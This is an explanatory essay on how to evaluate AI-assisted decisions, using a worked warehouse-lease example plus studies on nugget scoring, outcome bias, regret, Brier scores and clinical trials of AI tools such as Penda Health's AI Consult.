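Three events are easy to confuse: the fact appears in the transcript, the manager can state it afterwards, and the decision is based on it. An assistant may mention the doors in the middle of a long reply that the manager only skims. Another manager may remember the doors and still sign lease B because its rent is the lowest.

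A judge has to read the transcript to check whether a fact appears in it, which exposes the judge to the style the evaluators were trying to hide. The evaluators can test the manager's knowledge without the transcript. After he commits to a lease, they close the chat and the dossier and ask him to write down everything he knows that bears on the choice.

To find out which facts the manager relied on, they can read the "facts relied on" line in his decision record or ask him which lease he would have signed if B's doors had been new. If he says B, the doors probably decided it. People may invent such reasons afterwards, so a stronger test is to give some managers a dossier in which the doors are new and see whether more of them choose B. This shows how much an arm as a whole relied on the fact, but not whether a particular manager did.

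### A list for the warehouses

The experts write the list and the weights before anyone sees a case, so neither arm's records can influence them. Each fact has to be small enough for a judge to mark it present or absent. The experts also decide what is enough for credit. For example, "The tenant of B has to pay for new doors" might count, while "B's doors are old" might not.

Suppose the list has 12 facts with a total weight of 20. The table shows which facts each of two managers wrote down, one manager from each arm. Costs are in thousands of euros over the whole lease.

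| Facts on the list | Weight of each | Manager with the plain assistant | Manager with the headings assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant pays for B's doors (45) and for C's roof (130) | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Rent: A 355, B 340, C 345 | 2 | 2 of 3 (A and B) | 3 of 3 |
| The landlord pays for all repairs at A | 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Heating: A 30, B 28, C 25 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Insurance: A 15, B 17, C 20 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
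| Number of facts | | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Total weight | | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The score is weighted recall, the share of the total weight that the manager surfaced:

weighted recall = Σ(wᵢ × xᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of fact i, and xᵢ is 1 if the judge finds it in the manager's answer and 0 otherwise. The manager with the plain assistant scores 13 / 20 = 0.65 and the other scores 12 / 20 = 0.60. A simple count would rank them the other way round, at 0.58 and 0.75.

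The weighted score is the better guide here. The manager with the headings assistant knows every rent and running cost, but on those figures B looks cheapest at 385, so he is likely to sign a lease that will cost 30 more than A. The other manager is missing some facts, but he knows enough to see that the doors make B more expensive than A. The repair bills have a weight of 3 because overlooking either one changes which lease looks cheapest. Heating and insurance together come to 45 for each lease, so they don't affect the ranking.

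The ranking depends on the weights, however. If the experts had given the repair bills a weight of 2, the total would be 18 and the scores would be 0.61 and 0.67, with the headings assistant ahead. The order changes at a weight of 2.5. Experts could reasonably disagree by that much, so evaluators should report whether their conclusion holds under other plausible weights. They could also base each fact's weight on the loss from overlooking it. A manager who overlooks only the doors picks B and loses 30, while one who overlooks only the roof picks C and loses 120, so the roof would get four times the weight of the doors.

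Recall alone makes guessing free, so the score also needs a penalty for false facts:

score = (weight of listed facts present − weight of false facts) / total weight

A false statement that contradicts a listed fact subtracts as many points as that fact would have earned, and any other false statement about the leases subtracts one point. If the manager with the plain assistant also wrote that the tenant pays for repairs at A, he would lose 2 points and his score would drop to 11 / 20 = 0.55, below the other manager's.

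### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have long counted facts in this way to study group discussions. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member's sheet listed only two of A's good points, a different two for each person. Together the members still had all the information, but A looked weak to most of them, and only 18% of these groups chose A. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

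Stasser and Titus also had the students write down what they remembered about the candidates before and after the discussion, the same kind of test the warehouse managers would take. After the discussion, the students were better at recalling the winning candidate's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. The discussion did not noticeably spread the missing facts.

This research also supports weighting the facts. In Winquist and Larson (1998), *Information pooling*, groups of three had to work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many unshared facts they discussed. If every manager has already seen the rents on the first page of the dossier, repeating them raises the assistant's count but doesn't help the managers decide.

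Two recent experiments used a language model to facilitate such discussions and found that the number of facts mentioned and the quality of the choice can change independently. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five chose a host city for a sporting event, with 30 facts distributed among the members. In 70 of the groups, GPT-4o kept track of the arguments and encouraged quiet members to speak, but was not given any of the facts. These groups mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no facilitator. However, 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups with no facilitator, a difference that could be due to chance.

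Alsobay and colleagues then worked out which city was favoured by the facts each group had mentioned, counting every advantage and drawback equally. The facts favoured the best city in 63% of the groups with the GPT-4o facilitator and 60% of those without one, so the extra facts barely changed how often the evidence favoured it. Only 23% of the facilitated groups chose the best city, so at least 40% mentioned facts that favoured it but chose another. Some may have had good reasons to weigh the facts differently. But the researchers counted facts mentioned in the chat, and these may not have influenced the other group members.

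*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found that facilitation can improve a group's choice without significantly increasing the number of facts its members reveal. In the study, 138 groups of three chose the best of three job candidates. A third of the groups had an LLM facilitator that wrote to everyone, a third had one that messaged each member privately, and the rest had none. Both kinds of facilitation raised the share of correct choices from 32.6% to 56.5%. Groups without a facilitator revealed an average of 1.7 facts about the best candidate that only one member had known. The average was 2.3 with the shared facilitator and 1.9 with private messages, but only the first was significantly higher than 1.7.

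The private messages may have worked by helping people use the facts that came up, or by helping them agree. A choice counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and both kinds of facilitation made unanimous votes much more likely. Either way, a fact count would have missed most of the benefit of the private messages, so evaluators who count facts should also score the choice itself.

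### Nugget scoring

The procedure for marking facts present or absent comes more from research on search engines. TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), needed a way to grade answers that could be partly right, such as answers to "Who is Christopher Reeve?" In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees describes a pilot in which a human assessor listed "nuggets", facts that the assessor could judge present or absent in an answer. The assessor also marked the nuggets that a good answer had to include as vital. For Reeve, the vital nuggets were his acting, his accident and his treatment, while his autobiography was optional. Recall was the share of vital nuggets that an answer included. If the two repair bills were the only vital facts in the warehouse case, one manager would score 1 on recall and the other 0.

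Even yes-or-no marking involves some judgement. Some teams in the 2004 evaluation submitted the same set of answers twice, and assessors marked each copy separately. In *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees reports that 12 of the 64 questions in one such pair received different scores, although the two averages differed by only 0.012. The average for an arm of 100 managers should likewise be much more reliable than any one manager's score.

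Writing and marking the lists takes a lot of work, so TREC's organisers have tried using language models to do it. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) describes two versions. In one, a model drafts the nuggets, and an assessor edits them and checks every answer. In the other, models do everything. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, compared the results for 45 sets of answers. Assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write a list from scratch and about one hour to edit a draft.

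The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Averaged over all questions, the fully automatic scores agreed well with those based on edited lists and human marking (τ = 0.89, or about 94% of pairs in the same order). On individual questions, the average τ was only 0.49, or about 75% of pairs. That average rose to 0.66 when the model used the edited lists and did only the marking.

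The warehouse study has a single dossier, so it is comparable to a single question, where the automatic method is weakest. People should therefore write the list, which takes only a few hours for one dossier. A model could then mark the 200 records, with people checking a sample from each arm. The check matters because GPT-4o marked more strictly than the human assessors. On the same edited lists, it marked 27% of the nuggets as fully present, compared with 36% for the humans, and it marked many more as partly present than they did. Strict marking would disadvantage an arm whose managers wrote in fragments.

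### Facts that never reached the user

Goh and colleagues used a grid with similar scoring for AI-assisted decisions in their trial of diagnostic reasoning. Physicians earned up to one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to two for the findings that supported it and up to two for the findings against it. A wrong diagnosis earned nothing, but the physician could still get credit for sensible reasoning about it.

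The physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%. The researchers also gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, three times each, and mixed its answers in with the physicians' grids for blind scoring. Its median score was 92%, and its estimated lead over the physicians without GPT-4 was 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). GPT-4 could evidently supply most of what the grid rewarded, but the physicians who used it scored little higher than those who didn't. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, so the result still rests on 50 physicians and a model from 2023.

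Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain the gap. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the physicians typed whatever they liked, so the useful facts may never have come up in the physicians' conversations. Or the physicians may have seen the facts and ignored them. The grids don't show which happened. In Bean and colleagues' study of the public, the facts clearly did come up, since the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often as their users named one.

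Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. The physicians had one hour for up to six cases and earned no points for anything they knew but didn't write down, whereas a model can fill in every box without running out of time. This would exaggerate the model's lead over the physicians, but it wouldn't bias the comparison between the two groups of physicians, who worked under the same time limit.

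### Long answers

The more a person writes, the more listed facts the text is likely to contain. Voorhees points out that a search system could get perfect recall on every question by returning the entire document collection. To discourage this, TREC gave each answer an allowance of 100 characters per correct nugget and lowered its precision score if it was longer:

precision = allowance / length, or 1 if the answer is within the allowance

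F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The number β sets how much more important recall is than precision, and changing it can greatly alter how systems rank. In the pilot, which used β = 5, a system with answers of about 165 characters came fourth. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, that system rose to first, ahead of one whose answers averaged 936 characters.

The penalty may be too weak to stop a manager from pasting the assistant's reply into his record. If he pastes 3,000 characters that include all 12 facts, his recall is 1 and his precision is 1,200 / 3,000 = 0.4. With β = 3, the value used in 2004, he scores 0.87, while the manager who surfaced 0.65 of the weight in a short note of his own scores 0.67. With β = 1, the note would score higher, at 0.79 to 0.57.

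Preventing pasting is simpler. Alsobay and colleagues disabled copying from the participants' information sheets, and closing the chat before the managers write has a similar effect. Another option is to limit each manager to five facts. The five heaviest facts on the warehouse list weigh 12 in total. If both managers chose the most important facts they knew, the one with the plain assistant would score 11 / 12 = 0.92 and the other 8 / 12 = 0.67. The limit increases the difference between them from 0.05 to 0.25, because a long list of minor facts no longer makes up for missing the repair bills.

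### Assistants that know the list

An assistant can also score well because its developers have seen the list, or because its underlying model helped write it. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay on search evaluation, illustrates this circularity with BM25, a classic method for ranking documents by keywords. If researchers defined the relevant documents as the top 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 would get a perfect score whether or not it was any good. The essay argues that using several judge models or varying their prompts is not a lasting solution, because developers can build the same features into their systems. It recommends fresh human judgements and lists written by people, with nuggets that a model can't reproduce from the question alone.

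For the warehouses, "the tenant pays for C's roof" passes that test, but "repairs may be expensive" fails because any chatbot could produce it without seeing the dossier. An assistant that finds the fact about the roof by reading the dossier deserves credit, because finding such facts is its job. To prevent either assistant from learning the list in advance, the evaluators should write a new dossier for each study and withhold the list from both assistants' developers.

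### Facts missing from the list

Experts can overlook something important. Suppose one assistant with web search finds that the bridge to warehouse A will close for a year, adding 50 thousand euros in detours. A now costs 450 thousand euros, so B is the best choice at 430 thousand. A manager who learns this and signs the lease for B gets no credit for the most important fact in the case, and his choice counts as wrong under the answer key.

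TREC's assessors reduced this risk by writing their lists after reading all the answers. In a comparison of two assistants, that would give the more talkative assistant more influence over the list. Goh and colleagues instead refined their scoring on pilot cases from 13 participants who weren't in the trial, and finalized it before collecting the main data.

A pilot won't identify every relevant fact, so judges can also note any unlisted fact that seems important. A second panel, blind to the arms, would check whether each one is true and relevant. The evaluators would then add the facts that pass to the list and rescore every record. They should also publish the scores from the original list, since the arm that contributes most of the late additions will usually gain most from them.

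## Telling a good decision from a good outcome

Knowing every relevant fact doesn't guarantee that a manager will sign the right lease, and even if he does, he may still have a terrible year. Evaluators who score the choice itself therefore have to separate the quality of the decision from its outcome, which depends partly on luck.

Suppose lease A costs 360 thousand euros with a probability of 0.9, but a flood raises the bill to 760 thousand with a probability of 0.1. Its expected cost is 0.9 × 360 + 0.1 × 760 = 400 thousand euros. Lease B always costs 430 thousand. A manager who wants the lowest expected cost should sign A, which is also cheaper than B nine times out of ten. But if there is a flood, he pays 330 thousand more than a colleague who signed B, and a judge who looks only at the bills will rate the colleague higher.

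Recruiting more managers wouldn't solve this problem, because they would all be choosing between the same three buildings. Suppose 70% of the managers with the headings assistant sign A and 30% sign B, while 40% of those with the plain assistant sign A and 60% sign B. The expected cost per manager is 409 thousand euros in the headings arm and 418 thousand in the plain arm, so the headings arm has the better decisions. It also looks better if the warehouse stays dry, when the bills average 381 and 402 thousand. After a flood they average 661 and 562 thousand, and the headings arm looks 99 thousand euros worse. Spreading the managers over many warehouses in different towns would average out the luck, but this takes many cases when the bad event is rare.

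### Outcome bias

People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to disregard that knowledge when they rate the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. Each student rated both versions, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the difference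 smaller.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something the description left out. Another experiment made that unlikely by using gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 received an average rating of 7.5 if the gamble won and −6.5 if it lost. The result affected the ratings even when the person had turned the gamble down. Taking the certain $200 received an average of 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

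In the last experiment, the bias led participants to favour the worse decision. In Baron's class on thinking and decision-making, 111 students read about a fellow student who drew a card from each of two decks, winning $20 for a red card and nothing for a black one. In two of the four conditions, the student drew first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards and then switched to an ordinary deck, half of which was red. Switching makes sense after a black card, but after a red one the unknown deck looks more promising than before, so the student who lost the first draw made a better decision than the one who won it. Of the 29 participants who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

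In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. The replication used a single scenario. Because every participant learned the outcome, it also doesn't show whether success raises the ratings or failure lowers them.

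The raters may not have been making a mistake by their own standards. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 participants whether the outcome should count, and seven said no. The online participants mostly said yes, averaging above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 leaned towards no, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), so an instruction to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough. Evaluators should collect the scores before the outcome is known, or withhold the outcome from the judge.

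Outcomes are still useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A string of accidents, for example, is a reason to suspect bad decisions. Baron and Hershey also point out that outcomes can correct beliefs about the odds in similar cases. If warehouse A floods in three of the next four years, the 10% in the dossier was probably too low, and the evaluators should change it before the next study without marking down the managers who relied on it.

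### Keyed answers and regret

The simplest way to score a decision without its outcome is a keyed answer, which assumes that one option is clearly best and that all mistakes are equally serious. Regret drops the second assumption:

regret = expected value of the best option − expected value of the option chosen

For the leases, value is negative cost, so regret is the extra cost a manager should have expected from his choice. Suppose managers in the two arms choose as follows, with costs in thousands of euros.

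| Lease | Expected cost | Regret | Chosen in the plain arm | Chosen in the headings arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0 | 60% | 62% |
| B | 430 | 30 | 25% | 20% |
| C | 520 | 120 | 15% | 18% |
| Mean regret | | | 25.5 | 27.6 |

The mean regret for the plain arm is 0.25 × 30 + 0.15 × 120 = 25.5 thousand euros. The headings assistant does better by the keyed answer, 62% to 60%, but worse by regret, because its average decision costs the charity 2.1 thousand euros more. Five fewer managers in a hundred chose B, which lowers mean regret by 1.5 thousand, but three more chose C, which raises it by 3.6 thousand. With a hundred managers in each arm, neither gap would be distinguishable from chance (the standard error of the difference in regret is about 6 thousand euros), but the two measures could disagree in the same way in a study large enough to rule chance out.

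Calculating regret takes more inputs than writing a key, and those inputs can be wrong. If the probability of a flood is p, lease A costs 360 + 400p thousand, so B becomes the best choice once p exceeds 17.5%. Evaluators can change an input like p to check whether their conclusion depends on it. At p = 20%, A costs 440 thousand and has a regret of 10, while C's regret falls to 90. The keyed answer changes to B, but the headings arm still has the higher mean regret, 22.4 compared with 19.5.

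Expected cost also treats every euro alike, but a charity that would have to close after a bill of 760 thousand euros might sensibly pay 30 thousand more to avoid the risk. Evaluators who have told managers that only the average counts also have to score the managers' choices by that rule. Researchers often don't score decisions by the rule they gave participants. Of the 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that Hullman and colleagues found their framework could apply to, only seven analysed the decisions with the scoring rule they had used to reward participants.

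### Scoring stated probabilities

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that many different beliefs lead to the same answer when there are only two options. The answer therefore reveals little about the belief behind it. A manager who puts the risk of a flood at 1% and one who puts it at 17% may both choose option A, although the second is close to changing his mind. Asking for a probability as well shows the difference.

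The usual score for a stated probability is the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability and the truth:

Brier score = (p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Suppose a manager signs A and is 70% confident that it has the lowest expected cost. It does, so he scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Someone who signs C with 90% confidence scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, while someone who signs C with 40% confidence scores only 0.16. The keyed answer would treat the last two alike.

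The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so people can't expect to do better by stating a probability they don't believe. If a manager is 70% sure and says so, he expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If he claims to be certain, he expects 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. A rule that used the distance between the forecast and the outcome, rather than its square, would reward exaggeration, because he would expect 0.42 for honesty and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

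The score is therefore useful for detecting an assistant whose confident tone makes its users overconfident. Suppose 62% of the managers in the headings arm choose A, and everyone in that arm is 95% sure of their choice. Their average score is 0.62 × 0.0025 + 0.38 × 0.9025 = 0.34. If 60% of the managers in the plain arm choose A and everyone is 60% sure, their average is 0.24. The managers in the headings arm choose correctly slightly more often, but their score is worse because their confidence far exceeds their accuracy.

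Evaluators have to be careful about which statement they score. They can use the dossier to determine whether A has the lowest expected cost, but whether A floods depends on the weather. If the flood comes, a manager who correctly forecast a 10% chance gets a worse score (0.81) than one who forecast 30% (0.49). The better forecaster does better only on average, so scoring a single flood forecast reintroduces luck.

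### What a rational agent could have earned

A mean regret of 25.5 thousand euros is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it the managers could have avoided. Hullman and colleagues compare people with a rational agent who makes the best use of the same information. In the warehouse study, this agent signs A at an expected cost of 400 thousand euros but still gets flooded one time in ten, so perfect results are the wrong standard. Several of the studies they examined graded people as if 100% accuracy were possible, when even a rational agent couldn't have reached it.

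The benchmark depends on the information available, so it can differ between arms. With the assistant that discovers the bridge closure, a rational agent signs B for 430 thousand euros. Without it, he signs A, which now costs 450 thousand. The discovery is worth 20 thousand euros to a manager who uses it fully. If managers with web search average 445 thousand, they do better than a rational agent without it but capture only a quarter of the discovery's value. A single regret figure would combine the value of the information with people's failure to use it.

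Hullman and colleagues divide the shortfall by its source. A manager may start with a wrong idea of how often warehouses flood. He may misread the dossier, or read it correctly and fail to adjust his beliefs, or believe that A is cheapest and tick B by mistake. Asking him what he believes and what facts he knows helps to tell these errors apart. This analysis assumes that he understood the task. If he didn't, random assignment still lets the evaluators say that one assistant changed the choices, but they can't call the choices bad by a standard nobody explained to him.

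Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply the rational agent to people who receive a recommendation from an AI in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They assume each person has an opinion before seeing the recommendation. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the person or always following the AI. The benchmark is a rational agent who follows whichever looks better in each case. Suppose managers choose among many sets of leases, first alone and then with the assistant's recommendation.

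| Whose choice counts | Mean regret (thousand euros) |
|---|---|
| The managers' first choices | 40 |
| The assistant's recommendations (baseline) | 30 |
| The managers' final choices | 24 |
| A rational agent who has to follow the assistant as often as the managers did | 12 |
| A rational agent who is free to choose between the two (benchmark) | 10 |

The benchmark isn't zero because both opinions are sometimes wrong. The managers gained 6 thousand of the 20 thousand euros between baseline and benchmark, or 30%. Following the assistant too often or too seldom cost them 12 − 10 = 2 thousand (10%), and following it in the wrong cases cost 24 − 12 = 12 thousand (60%). Advice to trust the assistant more, or to trust it less, would therefore have done little for these managers, who needed help recognising its mistakes.

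Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues used questions from an American law school admission test. People with AI help beat the baseline but captured only a small part of the possible gain. They followed the AI too often, as Bansal's team had suspected, but they lost much less from that than from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational agent would have gained almost nothing from their opinions. We can't learn much from a study like that about how well people and AI complement each other. The benchmarks are also estimates. When every case is unique, the main method overstates what a rational agent could achieve, though a more cautious method led to the same conclusions.

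### The option that nobody tried

The dossier gives an expected cost for all three leases, including any that nobody signs. Outside the laboratory, evaluators usually see only the outcome of the choice someone made. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with this problem in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a court judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the court judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a system that calculates risk scores from age and criminal history. The system is a fixed formula, not a chatbot, but the court judge made the final decision, so these were AI-assisted decisions.

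The court can make two kinds of mistake. It can release someone who then commits a new crime, or it can demand bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. The researchers can observe the first mistake but not the second, because that person was never released on a signature. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

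Random assignment still lets researchers compare the arms. Suppose each arm has 1,000 cases, and 750 people in each would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. The researchers don't know this number, but random assignment makes it about the same in both arms. They can count the people who were released on a signature and stayed out of trouble, say 600 without the recommendations and 580 with them. The rest of the 750 had to post bail unnecessarily, 150 in the first arm and 170 in the second. The difference of 20 would be the same if the unknown number were 700 or 800. This works only if the recommendation affects people's behaviour solely through the court's decision, so the arrested person must not learn about it.

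The trial's interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The court judge agreed with the AI's recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown them, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake or in the two combined. An evaluation that counted how often people took the AI's advice would have found an effect, even though the decisions were not significantly more accurate.

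No arm of the study used the formula alone to make decisions, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, using it alone would clearly have led to unnecessary bail more often than the court judge's own decisions did. Whether that makes the formula worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a release followed by a new crime. The judge's own decisions were clearly better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better.

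Luck still affects this measure. If the court releases someone with a 5% risk of committing a crime and he commits one, the decision counts as a mistake, even though it may have been the best one available. This is tolerable when comparing arms, because random assignment gives both about the same amount of bad luck, but it would be unfair to judge a single decision this way. The measure also doesn't account for whether bail would have prevented the crime.

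### Decisions without an answer key

Many decisions have no answer key and no outcome that evaluators can wait for. Evaluators can then ask a panel of experts to score the decision records. This assumes that the experts can agree on what is reasonable and that the records contain enough information to judge it. The panel should not know which study arm a record came from or how the decision turned out.

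Goh, Gallo and colleagues used this approach in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), a follow-up to their trial on diagnosis. The new trial covered decisions about what to do next for a patient, such as whether to biopsy a lump in the lung at once or keep watching it. These decisions depend on the patient's wishes and how likely he is to return for a check-up. For each of five cases, a panel of five experts worked in rounds to develop a list of acceptable answers and the points each would earn. Half of the 92 physicians had GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources, and all had one hour.

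Two of three graders scored each of 400 completed cases, including 25 that GPT-4 had answered alone, without knowing which arm the case came from. The two graders agreed on 82% of the cases. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80 overall but only 0.58 for the first case. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. After allowing for differences between physicians and between cases, the estimated gain was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

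Longer answers could explain some or all of this gain. The rubric gave points for every acceptable answer and took none away for wrong ones, so writing more could never lower a score. Suppose a rubric has 20 points, one for each acceptable step. A physician who names seven acceptable steps scores 35%, and one who names nine acceptable steps and three harmful ones scores 45%. If each harmful step lost a point, the second physician would score 30%. The team acknowledges that the physicians with GPT-4 may have scored better only because they wrote more, and the model used to estimate the 6.5-point gain did not adjust for length. The high κ doesn't rule this out, because all the graders used the same rubric.

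Other explanations are more favourable. The physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the researchers suggest that consulting it made them pause and consider the patient's circumstances. Adjusting the scores for response length wouldn't show which explanation is right, because it could also remove a real advantage, as it can with chatbot answers.

Limiting the space for answers would make a better test. The team's earlier trial on diagnosis did this, and GPT-4 made no clear difference to the scores, but the tasks in the two trials were too different to conclude that length produced the later gain. The management trial could be repeated with room for three actions per question and a deduction for any action the panel considers harmful. If most of the 6.5-point gain remained, verbosity would no longer be a plausible explanation for it.

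## Studies in which ratings on paper and later results disagreed

The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trials worked on written cases, so researchers could not follow patients to see whether higher scores led to better health. In a few studies, judges rated the written work and researchers later recorded the results. Two of these tested the same AI tool in the same Kenyan clinics.

### AI Consult in Kenya

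Penda Health is a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, see most of the patients. The network's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the electronic record while the officer fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for optional advice, or a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer makes the final decision.

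*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. A random half of the officers at each clinic had the tool. A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 visits and rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counting as an error. Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit to ask whether they felt better.

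Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial designed mainly to measure patients' results. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

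| Measure | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, judged from the record | 16% fewer errors with AI (95% interval 7–24%) | Odds ratio for a better rating 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Treatment plan, judged from the record | 13% fewer errors (7–18%) | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| History or completeness of the notes | 32% fewer errors (22–41%) | 1.68 (1.24–2.27) |
| Patients' results | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without (p = 0.23) | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |

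The improvements on paper were large. The 2025 figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57 of every 100 visits without the tool and 49 with it. If, for example, 60% of the diagnoses made without AI were rated "appropriate" or better, the 2026 odds ratio of 1.74 would mean a share of 72% with AI.

Patients' results didn't clearly improve in either study. The 2025 comparison is weak because only about 39% of patients answered the call. The 2026 trial reached nearly all of its patients, and they were also equally satisfied with and without AI.

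### What the reviewers could see

The 2025 reviewers didn't know which visits had involved AI, and they knew nothing about the tool or the study's purpose. For the 2026 trial, Agweyu and colleagues describe removing the study arm from the summaries the panel used to judge treatment failure. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* adds that the panel also rated the notes without knowing whether the officer had used AI.

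So the reviewers' beliefs about AI probably had little effect on the scores, but the notes could still differ in style. By the end of the 2025 study, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. In the 2026 trial, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. The same six physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that had come with red alerts, so they may have learned to recognise its wording if they did that work first. Neither paper describes asking the reviewers to guess the arm, which the cardiologists in the heart trial did.

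Korom's team also gave the reviewers' form to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, and o3's showed 16% and 19% fewer. The physicians' ratings showed 16% and 13% fewer. Both models' ratings also showed a much larger improvement in history-taking than the physicians' did, 46% compared with 32%.

Korom and colleagues suggest that the larger effects could be a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. AI Consult is a language model that checks the record, so an officer who adds details until the alert disappears is tailoring the record to a system much like the judge. OpenAI also made all three models, paid for the study and employed several of its authors.

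Two physicians who read the same record agreed only weakly on whether it contained an error (κ between 0.22 and 0.29). Random mistakes like these dilute a real difference, so the models could also have found larger improvements because they judged more consistently. But the models should then have found larger improvements in every category. GPT-4.1 found the same 10% reduction in testing errors as the physicians, and o3 found the same 16% reduction in diagnostic errors. The discrepancy was largest in history-taking, where a fuller note is most likely to look like better care.

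The models agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This makes them useful for screening large numbers of records, but it doesn't rule out judge leakage, because a model can agree with a physician on most visits and still rate one arm too highly.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions

In the 2026 trial, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI and 94 of 4,654 without it. The raw odds ratio is

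(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

which is slightly unfavourable to the tool. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours it. News coverage could therefore give either impression. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's article gives the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

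The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two arms had different proportions of their patients at each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers rather than patients, and with only 103 officers, chance left some clinics very unbalanced. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI arm and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to come back for reasons unrelated to the tool, those extra failures would be attributed to the tool in the raw comparison.

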